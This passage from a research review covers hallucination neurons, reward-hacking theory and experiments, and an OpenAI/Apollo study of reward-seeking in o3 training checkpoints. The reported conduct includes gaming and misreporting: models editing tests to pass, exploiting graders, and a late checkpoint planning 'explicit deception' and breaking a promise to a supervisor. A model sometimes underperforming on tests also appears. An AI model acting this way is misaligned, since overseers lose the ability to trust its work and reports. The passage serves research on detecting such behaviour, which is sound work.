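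*We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* (Nguyen) describes another replication on Gemma 3 4B, in which one neuron seemed to dominate because its weight was 1.65 times the next largest. But according to *Progress — March 16–25*, a report from the same project, that neuron had an AUROC of 0.590 when used alone, compared with 0.703 for the best single neuron, and removing it lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1 percentage point. With a weaker penalty on larger sets, the classifier used 219 neurons instead of 38, and its accuracy rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. The small number of H-neurons is thus partly a result of the penalty's strength.

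Random neurons can do as well as selected ones if there are enough of them. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four models on medical questions, using neurons from a single layer. Selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets smaller than about 50, and the advantage had disappeared by about 300. In BioMistral 7B, 500 random neurons had an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best classifier. Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with equally small random sets, where selection helps most. Their comparison shows that some neurons are more informative than others, but not that the signal is confined to them.

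### Predicting false answers without preventing them

If H-neurons caused fabrication, switching them off should reduce it. Vaddi and Vaddi switched them off in three models, using 200 questions per subject, and the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Tripling the neurons' activity had no clear effect either. Vankadaru and colleagues also found no significant advantage for selected neurons over controls in any of 16 combinations of model and data set, though some combinations had too few false answers for a reliable test.

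Cavus and colleagues found that switching off nine H-neurons in Gemma unexpectedly lowered its accuracy on trivia, from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only 1 point of the drop was specific to the H-neurons. The researchers call the effect statistically significant, but their test compared switching off the H-neurons with no intervention, rather than with switching off random neurons.

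The lower accuracy may not contradict Gao and colleagues. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers when selecting the neurons. If they graded this experiment the same way, a model that answered "I don't know" more often would have lost points even if it fabricated less. Separate counts of false answers and refusals would show whether this happened.

A direction that detects fabrication can also be quite different from one that changes it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that perfectly separated real names from fake ones, but its cosine similarity with the direction that made models decline was only 0.12 to 0.20 in four models.

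Researchers can instead select neurons by how much they contribute to the behavior. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) studied models that call a software tool when they don't need one. Steering the neurons with the largest classifier weights worked no better than steering control neurons. Steering neurons chosen by their contribution removed 79–100% of the unnecessary calls in several Qwen models, while steering random neurons with the same distribution across layers did little. Attempts to control fabrication may therefore have failed because of how researchers chose the neurons, and a better choice might still work.

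### Testing the link between failures

The studies by Vaddi and Vaddi and by Cavus and colleagues measured only whether answers were right, so they did not test the claim that fabrication shares a cause with sycophancy and harmful compliance. Nguyen tested part of that claim by scaling 38 neurons in Gemma 3 4B and comparing the effects with those of scaling random sets of 38.

Two of Gao and colleagues' results held up. As α rose from 0 to 3, the share of answers that followed a misleading passage rose from 64.2% to 70.5%, while the same change to random neurons left it at about 66%. Most of these answers never changed, and the whole increase came from 138 of the 1,000 questions. Acceptance of false premises rose by 4.8 percentage points, and changing random neurons again had little effect.

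The result of the first test is hard to call over-compliance. *Current results*, a summary from the same project, reports that the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge if the passage conflicted with established facts. A model that followed the passage was therefore going against the user's instructions. The neurons seem to make Gemma rely on the text it is given, which is different from making it more obedient.

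The result for harmful requests was less stable. Nguyen first limited replies to 256 tokens, as Gao and colleagues had done, and harmful compliance rose by 6.2 points as α went from 0 to 3. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the increase was only 3.0 points and could have been due to chance. When the neurons were off, Gemma often began with a disclaimer so long that the 256-token limit cut off the harmful content before grading. Raising α shortened the disclaimers, so more of the harmful content fell within the limit.

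Nguyen concludes that the neurons make harmful answers more severe but not more common. On one grading scale, the share of highly actionable harmful answers rose from 3.8% to 14.0%. But a later version of the scale gave different results for the same replies. Harmful answers became more frequent by 2.3 points per unit of α on the first version and by 0.5 points on the second, an increase that could be due to chance. The second version still showed an increase in replies with substantial harmful content. Nguyen did not test for sycophancy, and by late March the project had not checked whether the scaling damaged Gemma's general abilities.

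Experiments with other methods have given conflicting results on whether fabrication and harmful compliance rise and fall together. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two failures did so in two models that process both images and text. Measures against hallucination made jailbreaks less successful, and a prompt designed to resist jailbreaks reduced hallucination. However, a prompt that makes a model more cautious could reduce both failures even if they had separate causes.

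Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, found the opposite in Llama 3 8B. They trained a direction on false answers to questions about common misconceptions, then steered the model away from it. At the strongest setting, accuracy rose from 14.4% to 26.1%, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. If over-compliance caused both failures, reducing one should have reduced the other. At a milder setting, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points and harmful compliance by 1.4, so part of the large increase may come from steering the model too strongly.

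Other evidence suggests that the failures differ inside a model. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes failed refusals as a shift toward generating step-by-step actions, and sycophancy as a broader weakening of independent judgment. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate internal directions even for false agreement and praise, two forms of sycophancy, which would be surprising if a single tendency produced all sycophancy.

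H-neurons carry a signal that predicts false answers, but so do many other neurons. The best evidence that they affect behavior concerns false premises and misleading passages, where the answer depends on how heavily the model relies on its prompt. Shapira and colleagues traced part of sycophancy to the same kind of reliance. A question about a stranger's birthday contains nothing misleading, and none of these experiments shows that scaling the neurons changes how often a model invents the date.

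## Reward hacking as the expected result of an incomplete score

Gao and colleagues looked among a model's neurons for a common cause of several failures, while Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, look for one in the score that developers train a model on. They argue that every score leaves out something the developers care about, and that a model trained on the score will neglect whatever the score omits. They conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They attribute sycophancy to a score that rewards users' satisfaction too much.

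This is the strongest theoretical case for the default framing, because it doesn't depend on the type of model or the method of training. Wang and Huang assume only that the model behaves as if it were maximizing a certain quantity, whatever mechanism produces that behavior.

### Workers paid for part of their job

The argument comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer could measure and reward what they produce. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers based on students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

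Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a building contractor shows how strong this effect can be. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor is willing to work some hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how they are divided, because an hour of any task takes the same effort. Under a fixed wage, the homeowner can therefore ask for careful work. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes the contractor focus entirely on speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the homeowner does best to offer no bonus.

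### The theorem and its proof

Wang and Huang put an AI model in the worker's place and the training score in place of the bonus. They make four assumptions, which they call axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two aspects.
- The evaluation covers fewer aspects than matter.
- The model's behavior responds to the evaluation.
- The model has a limited amount of effort to divide among the aspects.

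Let *w*ᵢ be the value that the designers place on quality *i*, and *r*ᵢ the weight that the score gives it. The alignment gap, λ, measures how far the score drives the model's behavior, as opposed to the designers' real aims. The model behaves as if quality *i* had the effective weight

λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if the score covers it

(1 − λ)*w*ᵢ if it doesn't

Effort improves each quality with diminishing returns, and the model divides its effort to get the largest weighted total.

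The proof starts by dividing each effective weight by the true weight. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unscored quality and larger for every scored one, so the model weights the qualities in different proportions from the designers. At the best division of effort, an extra unit is worth the same wherever it goes, since otherwise moving some effort would help. Suppose an unscored quality received at least as much effort as the designers would want. To keep the value of an extra unit equal across qualities, every other unscored quality would need at least its ideal amount and every scored quality more than its ideal amount, which would exceed the budget. Unscored qualities must therefore receive too little. Only one division gives the designers the most value, and the model's division differs from it, so the model's is worth less to them.

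Suppose designers value accuracy and clarity equally, with a true weight of 1 each, but score only accuracy, also with a weight of 1. If the alignment gap is 0.5, the effective weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the model divides effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, or 4 to 1. With a budget of 10, it spends 8 on accuracy and 2 on clarity. The true value is √8 + √2 ≈ 4.24, compared with 4.47 for an even split. The table repeats the calculation for other alignment gaps.

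| Alignment gap | Effort on accuracy and clarity | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 and 5.0 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 2.35 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 and 2.0 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 10.0 and 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

### What the alignment gap assumes

The theorem assumes that the alignment gap is above zero. If the gap is zero, the model divides its effort exactly as the designers want, however little the score covers. Wang and Huang defend their third axiom by noting that alignment training would be useless if evaluation had no effect on behavior. That is true, but it requires only that the score shape the model during training. It doesn't follow that the finished model still favors the score over what the designers wanted.

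Any real system is likely to have some gap, but the harm depends on its size. In the example, a gap of 0.1 reduces the true value by about 0.1%, and a gap of 1 reduces it by 29%. The theorem sets no minimum for the gap and therefore none for the amount of reward hacking. By contrast, Kalai and colleagues' theorem on fabrication gives a minimum error rate that depends on the training text. Wang and Huang suggest measuring the gap by comparing how a model behaves with and without evaluation, but they report no measurements.

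The theorem also treats a single overall score as if it covered only one quality, but one number can combine several. If the score in the example were accuracy plus clarity, the model would split its effort evenly. Wahi (2026) likewise notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a single score can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task. Problems arise when the score omits a quality or gives it the wrong weight, as most scores for complicated work probably do.

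Wang and Huang use a fifth axiom to argue that the problem gets worse as agents gain tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of qualities that matter grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair interacts, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

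They conclude that reward hacking grows more severe without limit, but this doesn't follow from lower coverage alone. Severity also depends on how much the score overweights what it covers. Suppose that 100 qualities matter equally and the score covers one, again with a weight of 1 and an alignment gap of 0.5. The loss is only about 0.5% of the true value, compared with 5% when the score covered one quality out of two, because the extra effort goes to just one of the 100 qualities. If the score gave that quality a weight of 100, the loss would be about 80%.

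### Neglecting the work and tampering with the test

Neglect is also milder than what many people mean by reward hacking. In the theorem, a model can raise its score only by producing more of the scored quality, so the gain in accuracy is real. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a worse case in a footnote. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Her students' higher scores would not have reflected any learning.

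The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward hacks into four levels. A model may exaggerate surface features such as length, take shortcuts such as inventing the reasoning behind a correct answer, exploit the biases of whatever judges it, or alter its environment, for instance by rewriting the tests for its code. The equilibrium theorem best fits the first level. Wang and Huang conjecture, but say they have not fully proved, that a sufficiently capable agent will start to undermine its evaluation because honest effort brings diminishing returns while manipulation becomes more rewarding.

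According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), developers generally need to change what they reward when a model exploits a flawed score, but usually need to fix the environment when the model exploits a glitch in it. The paper describes the boundary between the two cases as fuzzy, though, because the score and the environment together define the task.

Some reward hacking does come from correctable bugs. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports an audit of 4,352 records of an agent's attempts at tasks. The audit confirmed four hacks, all from repeated attempts at the same task, so repairing that task would have removed all four. The paper attributes them to defects in task data and evaluation software rather than to any strategy of the model's. The audit counted a case only when a specific action could be linked to manipulation of the evaluation, so it may have missed others.

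### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could make things worse. They compare policies, or ways of behaving, by their average total reward *J*. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

*J*(proxy, A) < *J*(proxy, B) and *J*(true, A) > *J*(true, B)

Moving from A to B then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

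Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward.

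The second proxy becomes hackable once the robot may act at random. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic, and only on half of all days, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, even though it is worth less to the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every random policy is allowed, there is always a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order, unless the rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is the same for every policy.

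The proof is simplest for policies that choose a whole plan at random. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst plans. Under each reward, any other policy then scores the same as some random mixture of those two plans. If a policy matches a mixture with a 60% chance of the best plan under the proxy, but one with a 40% chance under the true reward, then it scores higher than a mixture with a 50% chance under the proxy and lower under the true reward. The two rewards avoid such disagreements only if the percentages match for every policy, in which case they rank all policies identically.

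If the robot has a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and still distinguishes between some policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this theorem, which requires the policies to differ in more than one way.

By this definition, nearly every score that developers use is hackable, but that means only that a harmful change is possible. Training might never produce one of the two policies. Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters if a dishwashing score undervalues that outcome. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we can't tell from a proxy's hackability whether the trained policy will perform well or badly.

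### Which gaps count as hacking

Other definitions depend on the result of training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Wang and Huang instead compare the result with the best possible division of effort, so the two definitions can disagree. If the model in the earlier example began by spending 1 on accuracy and 9 on clarity, training would raise the true value from 4.00 to 4.24. Wang and Huang would still call the result distorted, even though the designers would be better off than before.

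A gap between the proxy and the true reward isn't necessarily reward hacking. Wahi points out that if the proxy always equals the true reward plus a constant, the gap may be large, but optimizing the proxy does no harm because both rank every output identically. Wahi's main warning sign is a proxy that rises while an independent measure of the task falls. The proxy may also rise while the work stays the same. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the rate at which an AI judge approved the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favored, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

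Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward rises and correctness falls under an automatic check that accepts some wrong answers. Let *p* be the share of answers that the check accepts and *q* the share of those that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then

*p*(1 − *q*)

Training raises *p*, but it may also raise *q*. If *p* goes from 60% to 70% while *q* goes from 30% to 45%, correct answers fall from 42% to 38.5%.

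In a simple simulated task, correctness rose along with reward when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start of training. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout. A flawed check therefore makes hacking possible, but whether it happens also depends on what the model already tends to do.

### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately trained a model on a score that left out the most important quality. They gave Qwen3-8B yes-or-no legal questions and told it to end each reply with its answer. The score rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, regardless of whether the reply gave the right answer or any answer at all. They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

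| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |

The model looked more like an expert but was much less useful. Its accuracy fell because it stopped answering most questions. It may have kept its legal ability, but the evidence is thin. It answered only about 35 questions after training, so its underlying accuracy when it does answer could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right.

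Sahoo and Shenk argue that never answering is the optimal response to such a score. Their proof assumes that a reply can contain the same citations, jargon and number of words with or without an answer. If so, both versions earn the same reward. Leaving out the answer earns more only when the replies with answers are shorter.

A length limit probably contributed to the missing answers. Replies could contain at most 256 tokens, but the score kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to 250 in the second half. The answer was supposed to come last, so a reply that reached the limit was cut off before giving it. Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room, and they suggest repeating the test with a higher limit.

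Either explanation fits Wang and Huang's theorem well. The model had a limited number of tokens and used nearly all of them on the scored qualities. But this was one training run of one model on an intentionally bad score, so it shows that an incomplete score can have this effect without showing how often that happens in ordinary training.

The size of the damage also depends on how missing answers are scored. Before training, the model answered 50% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, its average fell only from 0.10 to 0.03 after training.

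Sahoo and Shenk propose several repairs, including putting the answer first, capping the reward for length, penalizing missing answers and rewarding correct ones, but they have not tested these changes. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while replies late in training averaged about 1.0, so a correct short answer would need a bonus of more than 2 to score as well.

### Scoring more of what matters

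If an incomplete score causes reward hacking, an obvious remedy is to score more aspects of each reply. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using a list of criteria for each question and another AI model to check which criteria a reply met. One version used a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then judged the same replies.

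With the weak checker, the score rose sharply while the panel's ratings improved much less and leveled off. Of the criteria that the checker newly counted as met on medical questions, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong checker, this share stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak checker eventually lost a quarter of its gains, while the one trained with the strong checker kept improving.

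Using a stronger checker did not make up for what the criteria left out. Judges who used the criteria preferred the model trained with the strong checker, but judges who rated the replies without them preferred the original model. Training had made replies more complete, which was mostly what the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Wang and Huang's theorem predicts this kind of shift. But the judges were also AI models and may have had their own biases.

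Moya and colleagues show that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking correct answers. Accepted answers earn the same reward whether they are right or wrong, so the record does not show which ones are wrong. The researchers therefore add outside information from audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is correct. Their method pushes the model away from the errors that audits find, in a direction chosen to leave growth in the acceptance rate unchanged, so that correct answers replace the errors.

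They tested the method on a small model that had to replace digits in a sequence. The automatic check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After ordinary training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. The researchers had first taught the model both correct answers and hacks, so it already had a good alternative to hacking. Auditing a medical or legal answer would also be slower and less certain.

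### Limiting optimization

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker incentives when an employer can measure only part of a job, and Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest limiting the available policies or how hard training optimizes. A common way to do this is to keep the trained model close to the original. Wahi gives a bound on what this achieves:

change in the gap ≤ *M* × √(*d*/2)

Here the gap is the average proxy reward minus the average true reward, *M* is the range of the proxy's errors, and *d* is the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's output probabilities have changed. If errors range from −0.5 to 0.5 and *d* is 0.02, the gap can grow by at most 0.1.

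A small change to the model can still do more harm than a large one. In Wahi's example, a model has three equally likely outputs, and the proxy overrates only the second. A large shift toward the first output, with a divergence of 0.28, narrows the gap between the proxy and the true score. A shift toward the second, with a divergence of only 0.013, widens it from 0.33 to 0.40. Staying close to the original model limits the possible damage but doesn't prevent it.

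Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy for the worst true reward that has a given correlation *r* with the proxy. They prove that

true improvement ≥ *rP* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − *P*²)

where *P* is the improvement in the proxy and χ² measures how much the policy's behavior has changed. Both improvements are in standard deviations. If *P* is 1 and χ² is 2, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.46. With a correlation of 0.6, the bound is −0.2, so the policy might have become worse.

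In five test environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case results than those trained with an earlier method that only penalized changes in behavior. But the guarantee covers only situations the original policy sometimes encountered. Designers also have to assume the correlation, because they can't observe the true reward.

### Graders that change with the model

A model trained against a fixed grader has time to find the grader's weaknesses, so some developers change the grader during training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to update the proxy reward and proves, under its assumptions, that optimizing the repaired proxy won't produce a policy worse than the starting policy. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and grader that adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

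The simpler method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly drops some of the grading criteria at each training step and scores all replies to a question on the rest. A model can't rely on a template that satisfies one fixed list, and the paper reports less reward hacking as a result. However, the method only removes criteria, so if the full list omits accuracy or brevity, training still doesn't reward it.

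## Reward-seeking learned during OpenAI's o3 training

A user asked a model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained stray-looking data that described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

The model was a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, from the development of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied several such checkpoints in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Their summary for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, uses the odd-number request as an example of reward-seeking, or choosing actions because the model expects its grader to reward them.

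Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains the distinction with two cases. In the first, a well-known one, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because the program had no concept of a grader. In the second, a model might notice that it could fake a passing result on a software test, expect the grader to catch it, and do the work properly. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, describes this model as behaving as intended, "but not really for the right reasons".

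### Separating the grader's wishes from the developer's

If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a model that pursues the task and a model that pursues a high score from the grader will act alike. Researchers exposed a similar ambiguity in the coin-collecting agent by moving the coin. To run an equivalent test with a grader, researchers have to make a model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

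Researchers could state in the prompt what the grader rewards, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize it as a test. In one trial, a model sided with users over the grader described in the prompt because it reasoned that graders would reward doing so, which made it look loyal to users while it was seeking reward.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by further training. They generated thousands of articles, memos and textbook pages that presented a false claim as true, and trained the models to predict them. One document, a transcript of a staff meeting, listed the use of double quotation marks in computer code as one of OpenAI's core values. The documents described what people and graders prefer but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because the models being trained might have copied the behavior.

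In early experiments, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law requires a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law. This was a complication, because a model that follows a grader's preference might likewise be trying to please users, on the assumption that they want the same thing.

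To rule this out, the researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a style and another party preferred the alternative. In the other copy's documents, they swapped preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate of the style when the other party prefers it

If a model uses the style 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and negative for one that sides with the other party.

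### Early and late checkpoints compared

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from a training run meant to improve o3's abilities, with no safety training. They tested three coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. This required 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint.

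Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so later checkpoints had evidently not become more obedient to authority in general. The grader's advantage clearly grew on short programming problems, but results were mixed on longer, more realistic ones.

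Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately explained the results. One was that o3 favored the grader equally throughout training but became better at remembering the invented documents. Better memory would widen only the gaps involving the grader, because o3 had no strong preference among the other parties, so the flat gaps alone do not rule out this explanation.

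A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then found that it could finish its task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, and each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
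|---|---|---|
| **Early checkpoint** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late checkpoint** | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. For their main results on coding style, the researchers compare odds instead, because a rate already near 0% or 100% cannot go much lower or higher. A broken-promise rate of 87% gives odds of 87 to 13, or about 6.7, and a rate of 9% gives odds of about 0.1. The late checkpoint's odds were therefore nearly 70 times as high when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, while the early checkpoint's were only about twice as high.

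The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any invented documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing did not teach it to lie. The belief that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped it from lying, even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced lying well below its original level. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general.

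In one published attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that an honest reply would fail the grader's tests. It described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way. It does show that the model can break a promise without misunderstanding what its developer wants. The same difference between early and late checkpoints appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

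A more direct measure showed hardly any growth in reward-seeking. In other tests designed to bring it out, the early and late checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of attempts and acted to please it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues consider open reasoning a poor measure because a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it does. Even so, the evidence for an increase depends heavily on the method of changing beliefs.

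### Tests of the method

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On the three other tests, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader.

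They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had separately trained by rewarding code that passed its tests. Both models had learned to edit the tests. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These figures cover one coding habit on one set of short problems, although most of the other comparisons showed a change in the same direction. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

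In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the invented documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training many times before the method became reliable.

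The documents can also teach a model something researchers didn't intend. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a forum post by members of the team, describes an attempt to convince Kimi K2.5 that developers would erase some of its abilities if it scored too well on a test. The researchers wanted to see whether it would hold back. It sometimes did badly because it believed instead that the developers had already erased the abilities and that it wasn't smart enough to do well.

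The o3 result comes from one training run and a delicate method. It is still the most direct evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts its grader will reward.

### How an unrewarded trait spreads

No one rewarded o3 for thinking about its grader. To explain how training can spread a trait that the score ignores, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology in 1970. Let *s* measure how strongly a reply shows the trait, and let ω be the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then

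change in the trait's average level = average of (ω × *s*) − average of *s*

The right-hand side is the covariance of ω and *s*. It is positive when replies with the trait gain more probability than replies without it, whatever the reason.

Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions that come with a hint, and it follows the hint half the time. It is right 90% of the time when it follows the hint and 30% of the time when it doesn't. A training step multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.7. This multiplies the probability of following the hint by 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 1.15, raising it from 50% to 57.5%. The model becomes more likely to follow hints even though the score depended only on correctness.

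Soubki and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a very small Qwen model. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a hint from another person, and rewarded only correct answers. The hint was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. In runs where it was right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. A form of sycophancy can thus develop without human ratings when deferring to hints is a good way to be correct.

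The equation closely matched the measured changes, but this is limited support because the equation follows from the definitions of an average and a probability ratio, and so must hold for any trait that is a fixed property of the reply. The match shows that the researchers could estimate the equation's terms from samples. Predicting whether reward-seeking will spread also requires knowing whether replies that involve it earn more reward.

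### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

The forum post *Physics of RL*, from March 2026, proposes a simple model of that question. Let *p* be the chance that an AI model reasons about reward on a given task, *a* its average reward when it does so, and *b* its average reward when it relies on ordinary skill. Then

average reward = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If training follows the slope of this formula, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*). Meanwhile, the log-odds of ordinary skill rise at a rate proportional to (1 − *p*) × *b*(1 − *b*).

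If reward-seeking starts out rare but useful, with *p* at 0.001, *a* at 0.7 and *b* at 0.5, the first rate is about 0.0002 and the second is about 0.25, more than a thousand times as high. Ordinary skill will then catch up long before reward-seeking becomes common, and reward-seeking will lose the advantage that would have made it spread.

Training on many different tasks can change the outcome. Skill at sorting a list may not help a model write a legal summary, but the habit of asking what the grader wants might help with both. If reward-seeking carries over fully between tasks and ordinary skill doesn't carry over at all, training on 1,000 tasks reinforces reward-seeking 1,000 times as strongly as training on one. Its rate rises from 0.0002 to 0.2, close to the rate for ordinary skill. Spreading a fixed amount of training over the 1,000 tasks would slow both rates by the same factor.

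In the post's simulations, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even when it starts out very rare, provided the training includes enough different tasks. The number of tasks needed grows by roughly the same factor with each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to identify which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

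The argument that varied training encourages models to reason about the grader depends on two assumptions that nobody has measured in the training of a leading model. The first is that this reasoning earns more reward than simply doing the task, at least at first. The second is that it carries over between tasks better than other skills do. Arithmetic and careful reading also carry over well, so varied training should favor them too. If a model can earn nearly all the available reward through these general skills, thinking about the grader may add little. *Physics of RL* advises against taking its details too seriously and proposes testing them on small models in which researchers can control each quantity.

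### Habits that need not become goals

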